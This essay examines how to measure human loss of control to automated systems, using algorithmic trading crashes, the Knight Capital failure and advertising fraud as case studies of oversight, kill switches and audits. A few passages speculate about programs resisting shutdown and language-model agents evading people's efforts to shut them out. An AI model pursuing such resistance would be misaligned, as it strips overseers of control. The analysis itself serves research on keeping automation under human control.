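*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, points out that many proposed measures of disempowerment don't distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. If everyone has AI write their code, for example, they may simply be getting more done. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a related distinction between controlling AI systems and controlling the things people care about.

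A better measure would count the most money a program is allowed to have committed at any one time, instead of its total purchases. If a market maker's program buys $10 million of shares in a day but is never allowed to hold more than $200,000 worth at once, the measure would count $200,000.

Losses can exceed that figure, though. A faulty program that repeatedly bought 1,000 shares at $50.01 and sold them at $50.00 would never hold more than $50,010 of shares, but it would lose $10 each time. At 100 rounds a second, it would lose $1 million in under 17 minutes. The measure should therefore include the most a program could lose before a person or an automatic limit stopped it. Gross volume helps here because it indicates how quickly small errors can add up.

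The measure should also account for who chose the purpose of the spending. At $5 per thousand impressions, a daily budget of $1,000 buys the shoe company 200,000 impressions that nobody approves individually, but its marketing director chose the product, the goal and the budget. An agent with the same $1,000 and permission to start any business has far more discretion, so its spending should count for more.

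Finally, someone has to check that supervision is real. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) predicts that if organisations make AI easier to deploy without strengthening human authority, machines will initiate more decisions and there will be less real intervention by people. It suggests measuring how often people override AI systems in software operations. A low rate could mean that the system is very good or that nobody is paying attention.

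The forum post proposes giving supervisors examples they ought to flag and seeing whether they do, which helps to distinguish these cases. If an agency hides 20 bad campaign plans among 1,000 and its staff stop 18 of them, their approval is a meaningful check, but if they stop only two, most of the spending is unsupervised in practice. One reader replied that such exercises mainly catch failures that are easy to stage. They can miss problems with an organisation's incentives, such as when staff spot a fault but respond slowly or fear legal liability if they act.

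*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, models which groups can settle a decision and does not count money or deals. Such a group is called a decisive coalition, and it is minimal if it needs every one of its members. Suppose two people and a program form a board that decides by majority. Any two of them are a minimal coalition, so the people can outvote the program. If the program gains a veto, the board still has two human members, but they can no longer decide anything without the program because every decisive coalition must include it.

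Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose influence: fewer of them take part in decisions, AI systems gain decision-making power, or AI systems determine which options people see. At the extreme, a single group with no more members than it needs makes every decision. In algorithmic trading, two firms' programs can complete a share trade on their own, but a firm's owners or directors still have to decide whether to enter the market. Transaction volume counts only the trades, not the decisions to enter the market.

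### Five tests of control

No single number can capture all of this, because people can lose control of a market in several ways. Five questions would give a better picture than volume:

1. *What level of decision have people delegated?* The answer is the highest level (transaction, strategy or mandate) at which programs settle matters without a person seriously considering the alternatives. A billion delegated bids matter less here than one delegated choice of what a company is for. If a program supplies all the options, a person who picks one has delegated more than the signature suggests.

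2. *What range of goods do the machines deal in?* The relevant amount is the share of household and company spending that these goods represent, however many times they change hands. It also matters whether a system can move into new kinds of goods without a person extending its permissions. People who lose control of one narrow market can still use the rest of the economy to put pressure on it.

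3. *Could the activity continue without human buyers or owners?* To find out, one can trace the machines' revenue and funding back until the trail reaches people or circles back to the machines. Heavy trading between machines doesn't by itself show that they could do without people. In the example above, market makers A and B traded with each other, but their $20 came from the gap between what the pension fund paid and what the saver received.

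4. *Can people stop the activity and reverse its effects?* These are separate powers, since an exchange can halt trading without cancelling the trades already made. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* suggests studying whether trading becomes irreversible before people have really reviewed it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that formal authority can outlast any real influence. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which depends on keeping people who know how to do the work. A firm could find out by switching off its programs for a day.

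5. *Do people's income and bargaining power depend on it?* This test asks how much of what people live on would disappear if machines took over the activity, and whether people could still get concessions by refusing to work. Arthur, who expected the second economy to produce wealth without providing enough jobs, thought the main economic problem would become how to distribute that wealth. Income and bargaining power can also come apart. Someone who lives on dividends from a fully automated company may be rich, but can't go on strike.

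## When the machines failed, did people keep control?

### The $23 million book

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics, listed on Amazon for more than $1 million. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) explains that two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each used a program that set its price based on the other's.

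Eisen watched the two prices for a week. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just enough to be cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's, according to Eisen's account in Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon*. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

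A price rising 26.8% a day doubles about every three days and takes 51 days to go from $135 to more than $23 million. Neither rule was absurd by itself, since sellers commonly undercut rivals slightly, and a seller with better reviews might well charge 27% more. The price rose exponentially because the product of the two multipliers was above 1. If bordeebook had used 1.001, the product would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have fallen slowly.

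The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Then someone at profnath noticed and cut the price to $106.23, according to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*. Bordeebook's program applied its usual multiplier and set a price of $134.97.

One person ended the episode with a single change, and there is no sign that anybody bought the book at the inflated prices. But these programs acted only once a day, and at one round per millisecond, the same 51 rounds would have taken about a twentieth of a second.

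### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within 36 minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth about $55,000 that follows the S&P 500 share index and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's (CME) electronic platform. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, investigated together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) lists their preliminary findings of 18 May and full report of 30 September.

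At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when prices were already swinging, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its execution algorithm aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale would take.

High-frequency firms and other traders bought the first contracts. Some arbitrage programs bought E-minis and sold the shares in the index, which spread the fall to the stock exchanges. The high-frequency firms hold few contracts at a time, so they soon sold what they had bought, largely to one another. According to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

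The fund's algorithm counted all this as volume. During the crash, trading per minute was nearly eight times as heavy as earlier in the day. An algorithm that always supplies 9% of the volume would sell nearly eight times as fast in such a market. For example, if volume rose from 5,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, its sales would rise from 450 a minute to 3,600.

By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts in total, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that point an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped trading for five seconds, because the next trades would have pushed the price outside a preset range. Firms could still send, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange reopened with an auction, as it does every morning. The price steadied and then rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

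Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors who had left instructions to sell if a price dropped. Most prices were back to sensible levels by 3:08.

The exchanges then cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. The cutoff was a price 60% away from the share's value before the crash, so someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold at $17 did not.

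### What the fast traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency trading. In a survey that June, more than 80% of US advisers to small investors named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a main contributor.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues checked this in *The Flash Crash* (2017), using a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May that showed the account on each side. More than 15,000 accounts traded. The researchers picked out those that bought and sold all day while holding very little, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for 34% of volume in the three days before the crash.

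The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Even with the slower market makers included, the maximum was less than 6,000. The fund wanted to sell 75,000, so it needed buyers willing to keep the contracts, and those buyers would only buy at a much lower price.

Kirilenko and colleagues also compared how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second. While prices were falling, the high-frequency traders' pattern did not differ significantly from that of the three previous days, but the market makers' pattern did.

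Kirilenko and colleagues' best-known conclusion, that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it", comes from the working-paper version of their research, first circulated in 2010 and revised in 2014. They found that on an ordinary day, when the price is about to rise, these traders buy up the last contracts on offer at the old price. High-frequency traders made 34% of all purchases that took up a waiting offer, but 58% of such purchases among the last 100 contracts before a price rise. On a calm day, this brings the rise forward by a few milliseconds. When a huge seller is pushing the price down, the same habit removes the last remaining buy orders and speeds up the fall. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 accumulated contracts, and the price dropped further.

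The data count against the popular story that fast programs suddenly began behaving erratically. But their unchanged behaviour doesn't show that they played no part in the crash, because a habit that is harmless on most days can still be one of the conditions for a crash. The published version makes no causal claim from its comparison of holdings and prices, since each affects the other. The most unusual program that afternoon was the fund's, which people had chosen to run without a price limit. In the terms used here, that was a poor strategy-level decision by people, carried out in a market where machines made every transaction-level decision.

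### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker and market maker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software made unintended trades for 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 the firm stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. A counter was designed to stop Power Peg when a customer's order was filled. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the system and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

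In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept buying or selling because it received no signal that the customer's order was complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order.

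Knight's staff had several chances to stop the failure. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it, so whoever was watching had to remember it.

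The engineers suspected the new code was at fault, so they then removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers started running Power Peg as well.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. The share prices of 37 companies had moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six companies' shares, so nearly all of the loss stood. Knight merged with a rival, GETCO, the following summer.

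Knight's managers had the authority to disconnect the router at any moment, but they had no quick way to find out which machine was at fault and no rule requiring staff to disconnect first and investigate afterwards. An error in individual trades led to the owners losing the company's independence, which is as large a consequence at the mandate level as a firm can suffer short of closing.

### The controls

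The SEC had already adopted a rule to address this danger, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers to block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits before they reach an exchange. A broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but he attested only that Knight had "processes" for complying. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, the agency's first case under the rule.

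Other controls apply at the exchange or across the whole market:

| Control | When it acts | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | Before an order leaves the broker | Catch an error that looks like a normal order |
| Price band | When a share's price moves too far within minutes | Protect a firm that loses money inside the band |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | When the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | Help when only some shares collapse |
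| Kill switch | When a person or a program triggers it | Undo trades already made |
| Testing | Before new software goes live | Cover conditions that nobody thought of |

A pre-trade check at Knight could have been very simple. The SEC's order mentions that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer asks for 500 shares and the router has already bought 500, the next order to buy is wrong, and a program can detect this without identifying the cause.

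The first price controls on individual shares came within weeks of the Flash Crash. PLANSPONSOR describes a trial in which a 10% move within five minutes halted trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes. A more refined system, Limit Up-Limit Down, later replaced it. For most large companies' shares, exchanges now refuse trades more than 5% away from the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $50, no trade can take place below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the market stays at one of these limits for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

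The market-wide breakers pause all US share trading for 15 minutes at the first two levels and close it for the day at the third. They halted trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time.

EU law requires firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch, which cancels a firm's waiting orders and prevents new ones. A kill switch would have limited Knight's loss to whatever had built up before someone used it, but the firm would still have held the unwanted shares.

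European rules on testing are more explicit. Under the rules that accompany the EU's main law on securities markets, firms must test algorithms away from the live market, introduce them under preset limits and check every year that their systems can handle twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds. During its failure, Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds. US rules leave more to each broker's judgement, although the SEC treated Knight's lack of written procedures for installing code as a violation.

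Most of these controls say little about how a trading program should decide. They limit what may come out of it.

### Building an envelope

Engineers call such a boundary around a machine an envelope. In *Constructing Envelopes*, Marti, Lawrence and Steele used newspaper articles, congressional hearings and interviews to study how people built one around high-frequency trading in the United States between 2009 and 2016.

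They found three layers. The normative layer concerned the market's purpose, particularly the idea that small investors deserve fair trading conditions. The governance layer consisted of formal rules and oversight, and the practice layer consisted of changes in how people traded. Different groups built the layers, and each layer gave the next group reasons and resources to add its own. An example of changed practice from those years is IEX, a trading venue that delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds to reduce the fastest firms' advantage. The SEC approved it as a full stock exchange in 2016.

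According to Marti and colleagues, nobody involved needed to understand the algorithms completely. Each group used what it already knew to understand one side of the problem. A politician could judge whether an outcome was fair to small investors without reading any code. This matters even more for trading programs that contain machine-learning models.

The study has two limitations as evidence that people can always do this. Marti and colleagues chose high-frequency trading partly because the effort to constrain it had succeeded, so their study can show how an envelope comes about, but not how often attempts to create one fail. They also define success as a disruptive threat becoming an "unproblematic part of the field", which can happen because people have solved the problem or because they have got used to it.

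People were also slow to build these controls. Small firms began high-frequency trading around 2000, and it dominated the market by 2009, when work on most of the controls began. That work took about seven years. People would have less time to build controls for an industry that grew several times as fast.

### When halts added to the disorder

The new controls had their first severe test on Monday, 24 August 2015, after a weekend of fear about the Chinese economy. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the main findings of the SEC's research note on the day. E-mini futures fell by their 5% limit before the market opened, and trading in them paused from 9:25 to 9:30. The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 opened at 9:30 at 5.2% below Friday's close, fell to 7.8% below it within five minutes, and was back above its opening price by 9:40.

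Meanwhile many shares weren't trading on their main exchange. The New York Stock Exchange opens shares partly by hand on turbulent days, and by 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists. Exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and are bought and sold like shares, were already trading. Arbitrage programs normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of what it holds. Suppose a fund holds one share each of two companies, both worth $50 on Friday. One now trades at $46 and the other hasn't opened. If the second could be worth anything from $42 to $50, the fund is worth between $88 and $96. A program set to limit risk might bid $85 for the fund or not bid.

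Prices of many funds fell sharply, and the price bands triggered trading halts. There were 1,278 halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Each halt removed a price that other programs needed to value related funds and limit their risks.

The market-wide breaker failed to act for a different reason. It was set to trigger if the S&P 500 index fell 7%. The published index used Friday's closing price for every company whose shares hadn't yet opened for trading on the New York exchange, so it never showed a fall of more than 5.2%. At actual trading prices, the shares in the index had fallen by about 8%.

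The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* concluded that opening procedures and trading rules had made matters worse. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reported an industry view that fewer halts would have let supply and demand work better. It also described a survey in which fund providers, market makers and exchange officials agreed that the rules should change but disagreed on how. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, cautioned that the SEC's note gave only facts and no recommendations.

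The late openings can't explain everything. InvestmentNews noted that a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also swung wildly, although every share listed on Nasdaq had opened on time. 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that halts in some securities made others harder to price. Two years later, the SEC (2017) published a commissioned study of how the halts had affected options and futures, and still described its method as suited to "an exploratory analysis".

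The exchanges had a stake in keeping the controls. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* defended price bands and circuit breakers as protection for investors but accepted that the day had exposed weaknesses. People had lost some control to their own safety rules, which interacted in ways nobody had planned. They then adjusted the rules, and no one seriously proposed that human traders should take over again.

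### A market without common breakers

Cryptocurrency markets crashed on 10 October 2025 with far fewer shared controls in place. That afternoon, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Many traders had borrowed to bet on rising prices. A trader with $1,000 might hold a $10,000 position in bitcoin, so a 10% fall would wipe out the trader's own money. An exchange's software automatically sells such a position before that happens, so that the exchange isn't left with the loss. The sale lowers the price, which triggers the next sale.

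The data company CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of positions forcibly closed within 24 hours, belonging to more than 1.6 million traders. Bitcoin lost over a tenth of its value within hours, and many smaller coins briefly lost more than half. When forced sales didn't cover the losses, some exchanges also closed other customers' winning positions. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token meant to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents while staying close to a dollar elsewhere.

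No authority could have paused this market as a whole. Crypto trades around the clock on exchanges in many countries, each with its own rules, and when one exchange halts trading, traders move to the others. Prices partly recovered, but traders who had lost their positions did not get them back. Binance voluntarily compensated some customers, paying about $283 million by its own account.

Missing circuit breakers were only part of the cause. Traders had borrowed far more heavily than in the share market, and the tariff threat was real news that justified some fall in prices. A five-minute pause would not have reduced their debts, but it would have given them time to add money to their accounts, and given buyers time to notice that a token meant to be worth a dollar was selling for 65 cents.

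### What made recovery possible

One advantage share and futures markets had in these crises was that a single authority could stop trading. All E-mini contracts trade at the CME, so its five-second pause covered every buyer and seller. US shares trade on many venues. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Madhavan which found that the funds whose prices collapsed most completely in the Flash Crash were those whose trading was most scattered across venues. For this reason, single-share halts now apply on all US exchanges.

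Shares are also standardized, so exchanges can reverse a trade by returning the share to the seller and the money to the buyer. Few other deals are so easy to undo. Once an online ad has run, for example, people have already seen it, and the companies that received the bid request already have its data.

All orders went through registered brokers, so the SEC knew whom to question after Knight's failure and could fine the firm and demand changes to its software. An exchange can also disconnect a broker whose program is malfunctioning. Many crypto traders, by contrast, use exchanges that no regulator in their own country can reach.

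Investigators had records of what each account had done. *Impersonal efficiency and the dangers of a fully automated securities exchange*, a review for the British government's Foresight project, counts this among the benefits of automation, since electronic trades leave a trail that deals on a trading floor did not. The SEC and the CFTC still took almost five months to publish their full explanation of 36 minutes of trading. They had to piece together records from many sources, and the SEC later ordered exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. The Foresight review also warns that each firm sees only a small part of an automated market, so its decisions can easily have unintended effects.

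The power to cancel trades is a more mixed benefit. A firm that bought the $40 share for $15 during the Flash Crash might also have sold futures to protect itself. If the exchange then cancelled the purchase, the firm would still have the futures position, which would lose money as the market recovered. A firm that expects this may not buy in the next crash, when buyers matter most. Exchanges therefore have reason to cancel only extreme trades and to announce the limits in advance.

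Perhaps the greatest help was having an idea of what things were worth that didn't depend on their current market price. The companies whose shares fell by 60% in a few minutes had the same factories, staff and customers as before. Enough people and programs had a rough estimate of the shares' value to buy them once trading calmed down. Anyone could also tell that the book wasn't worth $23 million. Where nobody has an independent idea of what things should cost, a pause may give traders time but no way to tell which way the price should go.

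### Slow build-up and sudden failure

All these failures built up over years and then happened quickly. Knight left old code on its servers in 2003, broke it in 2005 and ran it in 2012. High-frequency trading grew for a decade before the Flash Crash. The systems seemed to work during those years, so there was little pressure to examine how they would behave under strain. This fits the warning view's claim that people can hand over more control than they realise while nothing appears to be wrong.

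A rule written beforehand ended the Flash Crash's 13-minute fall. People cancelled trades afterwards, but no one stopped the fall while it was happening. At Knight, staff had to act during the failure, and they made it worse. On this record, people kept control only by setting limits before a crisis and repairing damage after it, and they were of little use during it.

The failures did not become permanent, partly because the machines were narrow. A trading program could lose its owner's money, but it couldn't use its gains to stop anyone from switching it off. Knight's program was also ruining the people who could stop it, so they had a strong reason to do so. A program that made its owners rich at others' expense would have met less resistance. Language-model agents that can open accounts on many venues may be harder to shut out.

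Each repair also left the automated market more firmly in place. People added limits and records, and automated trading kept growing. Regulators can still change almost any stock market rule, but since the trading floors disappeared, there has been no large group of human traders to take over while the machines are off.

The controls also depend on abrupt changes in a number, as when a circuit breaker halts trading after an index falls 7% in a day. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence through falling wages and weaker bargaining power. That loss could take decades and happen while share prices rise, in which case it would not trigger a circuit breaker.

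## Whom these markets serve

A market could drift away from what people want even on an ordinary day, with every program doing exactly what its owner intended. Such drift is harder to notice than a crash or a runaway price, and judging whether it has happened requires looking at who gains when the programs work properly.

### Cheaper trading, and who keeps the gain

Algorithmic trading has probably benefited investors in large companies' shares. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's 2003 automation of price quotes. Clerks on the trading floor had previously sent out each new best price by hand. Automating this step made the exchange's prices much more useful to trading programs. The exchange switched a few shares at a time over about four months, so the researchers could separate the effect of automation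 from other market changes. They used the number of electronic messages per $100 traded as a proxy for algorithmic trading. They found that more algorithmic trading narrowed spreads for large companies' shares but had no clear effect on spreads for small ones.

The spread consists of what a market maker loses when the price moves against it just after a trade and what it keeps. The losses fell by more than the spread did, so investors paid less per trade while market makers kept more, at least for a while.

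A narrow spread is only an indirect sign of benefit. Trading benefits people when it moves shares to those who value them more, but nobody can observe on a real exchange how much each investor values a holding. Researchers can set those values in a laboratory. In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023) had volunteers trade an asset that was worth more to some than to others. Partway through, a public announcement revealed news about the asset's value. All the traders were people in some markets, while in others a program replaced one large trader, who had more cash and more of the asset than the rest.

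| Market | Share of possible gains achieved | Average human trader, compared with people only |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 35% | – |
| With a passive program, which posts offers and waits | 60% | No better or worse off |
| With an aggressive program, which accepts other traders' offers | 43% | Worse off |

The passive program greatly increased total gains and kept almost all of the increase. The aggressive program had no statistically significant effect on total gains. It took money from people by accepting their stale offers before they could react to the news. It also earned 49% more than the passive program, so a firm choosing between them has a reason to pick the one that did not measurably increase total gains.

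With both programs, prices became more accurate and less volatile. Corgnet and colleagues point out that these standard measures are an unreliable guide to welfare, so the improvement did not show that people were benefiting. Volunteers with low scores on a reasoning test earned more in the markets with programs than in those without, while high scorers earned less.

In the experiment, the passive program served its own side well, but the people trading with it gained nothing extra. Each market had only one program, so no rival could compete its profits away, and the experiment left out the cost of building the programs. Competition among real market makers should pass more of the gain on to investors, and the narrower spreads in New York suggest that some of it does reach them. The reassuring view therefore depends on competition as well as on programs that act in their users' interests.

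### The cost of the speed race

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimated the cost of the aggressive kind of trading using London data. Races to hit or cancel stale quotes made up about 20% of trading volume in their data. An average race was worth only about £2, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. Race profits averaged 0.42 basis points across all trading, or $2.10 on a purchase of $50,000. The researchers estimated that eliminating the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%, and that the races were worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

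Trading has grown a lot since then. At the same rate, the $275 trillion of US shares traded in 2025 would yield roughly $12 billion in race profits, although a rate from London in 2015 may not hold in New York ten years later.

Firms keep racing because they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by buying speed whatever its rival does, but both would do better if neither bought it. Suppose two firms compete for stale quotes worth $100 million a year, and the fastest equipment costs $30 million a year. If they are equally fast, they share the prize. One firm's yearly profit is then:

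| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays slow | $50 million | $0 |
| Firm buys speed | $70 million | $20 million |

Each firm earns more by buying speed, whatever the other does, so both buy it and earn $20 million each instead of $50 million. The $100 million still comes from market makers, who recover it from investors through wider spreads, but the firms now spend $60 million of it on cables, antennas and chips.

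Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found signs of this in American data on brief gaps between the price of the E-mini S&P 500 futures contract and that of the largest fund tracking the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit available from each gap hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13.

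This is good evidence for part of the warning view. The programs in the race do what their owners want, yet the owners would be better off if they all slowed down together. No owner can bring that about alone, and Critch describes the same problem among the boards in the production web. The race is weaker evidence that such waste keeps growing. Firms won't keep spending more on speed than they can win with it, so the value of stale quotes roughly limits that spending. The owners in the table also make money, as Christiano would expect.

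### Replacing the race with an auction

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed changing the exchange instead of the firms. In what they call a frequent batch auction, an exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price.

In a batch auction, the market maker in the earlier example has the rest of the interval to cancel its offer to sell 1,000 shares at $50.01 after their value jumps to $50.06. If it fails to cancel, the several firms that want the shares have to outbid one another, because arriving first no longer helps. Their bids push the price up towards $50.06, so the market maker loses little or nothing. A firm that is 5 microseconds faster than its rivals gains an advantage only if the news breaks in the last 5 microseconds of the interval. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that is 0.005% of the time.

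Critics have raised several practical objections to trading in batches. A firm that buys shares and sells futures against them would have to wait to learn whether the first half of its trade had gone through. If only one American exchange switched to batches, programs would go on racing at the other 16. American rules on getting the best price are also written for exchanges that have a price available at every moment. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds for years, then moved to continuous trading in March 2020.

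Some evidence supports batch auctions. Corgnet and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Aldrich and López Vargas in which they made trading easier and prices more accurate in markets with trading programs. Cboe has run auctions of up to 100 milliseconds in Europe since 2015, alongside its ordinary order books, but they account for only a small part of European trading.

The exchanges' interests may be a bigger obstacle than the practical objections. Budish, Lee and Shim argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that exchanges earn much of their income from selling fast connections and data feeds, which would be worth far less without a race. People still control the design of the market. A regulator could require all exchanges to switch on the same day, and the trading programs could not prevent it. But those best placed to change the design benefit from the present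 one, and more than a decade after the proposal, no major regulator has required the switch.

### Where the advertising dollar goes

Advertisers lose a far larger share of their money than investors do. The 2023 *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study*, from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), which represents large US advertisers, covered $123 million that 21 companies had spent on web advertising. Of each dollar that entered a buying platform, 29 cents went on fees and other transaction costs. The other 71 cents reached websites, but 35 of those cents paid for ads that no person had a chance to see, that nobody could measure, or that ran on sites built only to carry ads, which left 36 cents for ads with a reasonable chance of being effective.

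The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, far more than anyone at the advertiser could look at. Sites built only to carry ads, which the industry calls "made for advertising", accounted for 15% of the spending and 21% of the impressions.

Such a site is a simple form of arbitrage. Suppose its owner pays a social network 2 cents for each visitor who clicks on a headline about celebrities' houses. The article is a slideshow that displays 20 ads. At $1.50 per thousand impressions, the visitor brings in 3 cents, and the owner makes a penny. The impressions on these sites are cheap, and the ads do appear on the screen. Bidding programs favor the sites because many advertisers have set the programs to look for those two things, which is a poor goal.

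The waste shrank after the ANA drew attention to it. In the association's December 2024 benchmark, 43.9 cents of each dollar went to worthwhile ads, and the share spent on made-for-advertising sites had dropped to 6.2%. For the median advertiser, that share was about 1%. In Britain, the accountants PwC, working for the advertisers' association ISBA, found in 2020 that publishers received 51% of what advertisers spent, and could not trace another 15%. In a follow-up published in 2023, the untraceable share was only 3%.

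These improvements support the reassuring view, since staff at advertisers and platforms changed lists and settings, which changed where the money went. But the companies in the studies were large and had volunteered. Small advertisers with no one to audit their campaigns may have done worse. The waste had also gone on for years, even though the market records every bid.

### Ads that no person sees

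Some online ads are shown only to machines. In a scheme known as Methbot, which ran from 2014 to 2016, criminals rented more than 1,900 servers and used them to load counterfeit pages under the names of well-known publishers. According to US prosecutors, the software simulated mouse movements, scrolled down the page and stopped videos halfway through so that the visits looked human. Advertisers' programs bid to show an ad on each page load.

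Prosecutors put the cost to advertisers at more than $7 million. White Ops, the security company that exposed the scheme, had estimated that it took in $3 million to $5 million a day, and three days at that rate would exceed the prosecutors' total. Prosecutors tend to count only what they can prove, but White Ops sold fraud detection and stood to benefit from a high estimate. Many published estimates of ad fraud come from companies with the same interest, so the true scale of the problem is unknown.

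This is the closest either market has come to Alexander's loop of steel and mining robots, in which machines trade with machines and no person wants the result. Unlike that loop, which funds itself, Methbot needed a steady supply of money from marketing departments, and the proceeds went to human thieves.

Marketing departments keep paying for fake impressions partly because average results hide the loss. If a tenth of a campaign's impressions go to bots, an advertiser that pays $5 per thousand impressions is paying $5.56 per thousand impressions seen by people. If those thousand bring in $8 of profit, the campaign still looks like a success and nobody investigates. Platforms that take a percentage of spending also earn fees on fake impressions. Setting sales as the campaign's goal is a partial defence because bots don't buy products, but fraudsters can claim credit for sales that would have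 happened anyway.

Kevin Frisch, former head of performance marketing at the ride-hailing company Uber, said in 2020 that the company had turned off about $100 million of a $150 million budget for ads promoting its app and had seen almost no change in the number of installs. Uber's managers had full control of the mandate throughout, but they had not used it because the reports they saw, many of which depended on fraudulent data, made the ads appear to work. One inexpensive experiment was enough to expose the problem. This is a small, real case of the failure in Christiano's story about finance, in which people judge their machines by measurements that the machines or their operators can corrupt.

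### Personal data and free content

The reader of a web page isn't a party to the auction that her visit sets off. The platforms that act for the publisher and the advertiser can serve those clients faithfully while passing her data to companies she has never heard of.

The harm to individuals can be severe. In 2021 a senior official of the US Catholic bishops' conference resigned after a Catholic news site used commercially available data to link the official's phone to a gay dating app. *The Washington Post* later reported that a group of Catholics in Colorado had spent millions of dollars on app data to identify priests who used such services, and that brokers had obtained the data through ad exchanges. The bidding programs were working normally, since the auction had to describe the phone so that buyers could value the impression, but other people were willing to pay for the same description.

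In return, people get many services without paying for them directly. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up certain services for a year. The median answers in 2017 were $17,530 for search engines, $3,648 for online maps and $1,173 for online video. US internet advertising revenue in 2025 was about $860 per resident. If the survey answers are even roughly right, advertising pays for services worth many times what it costs, although consumers cover some of that cost through the prices of advertised goods. But most of the value in the survey comes from services on large companies' own platforms, which don't need to send bid requests to hundreds of outsiders.

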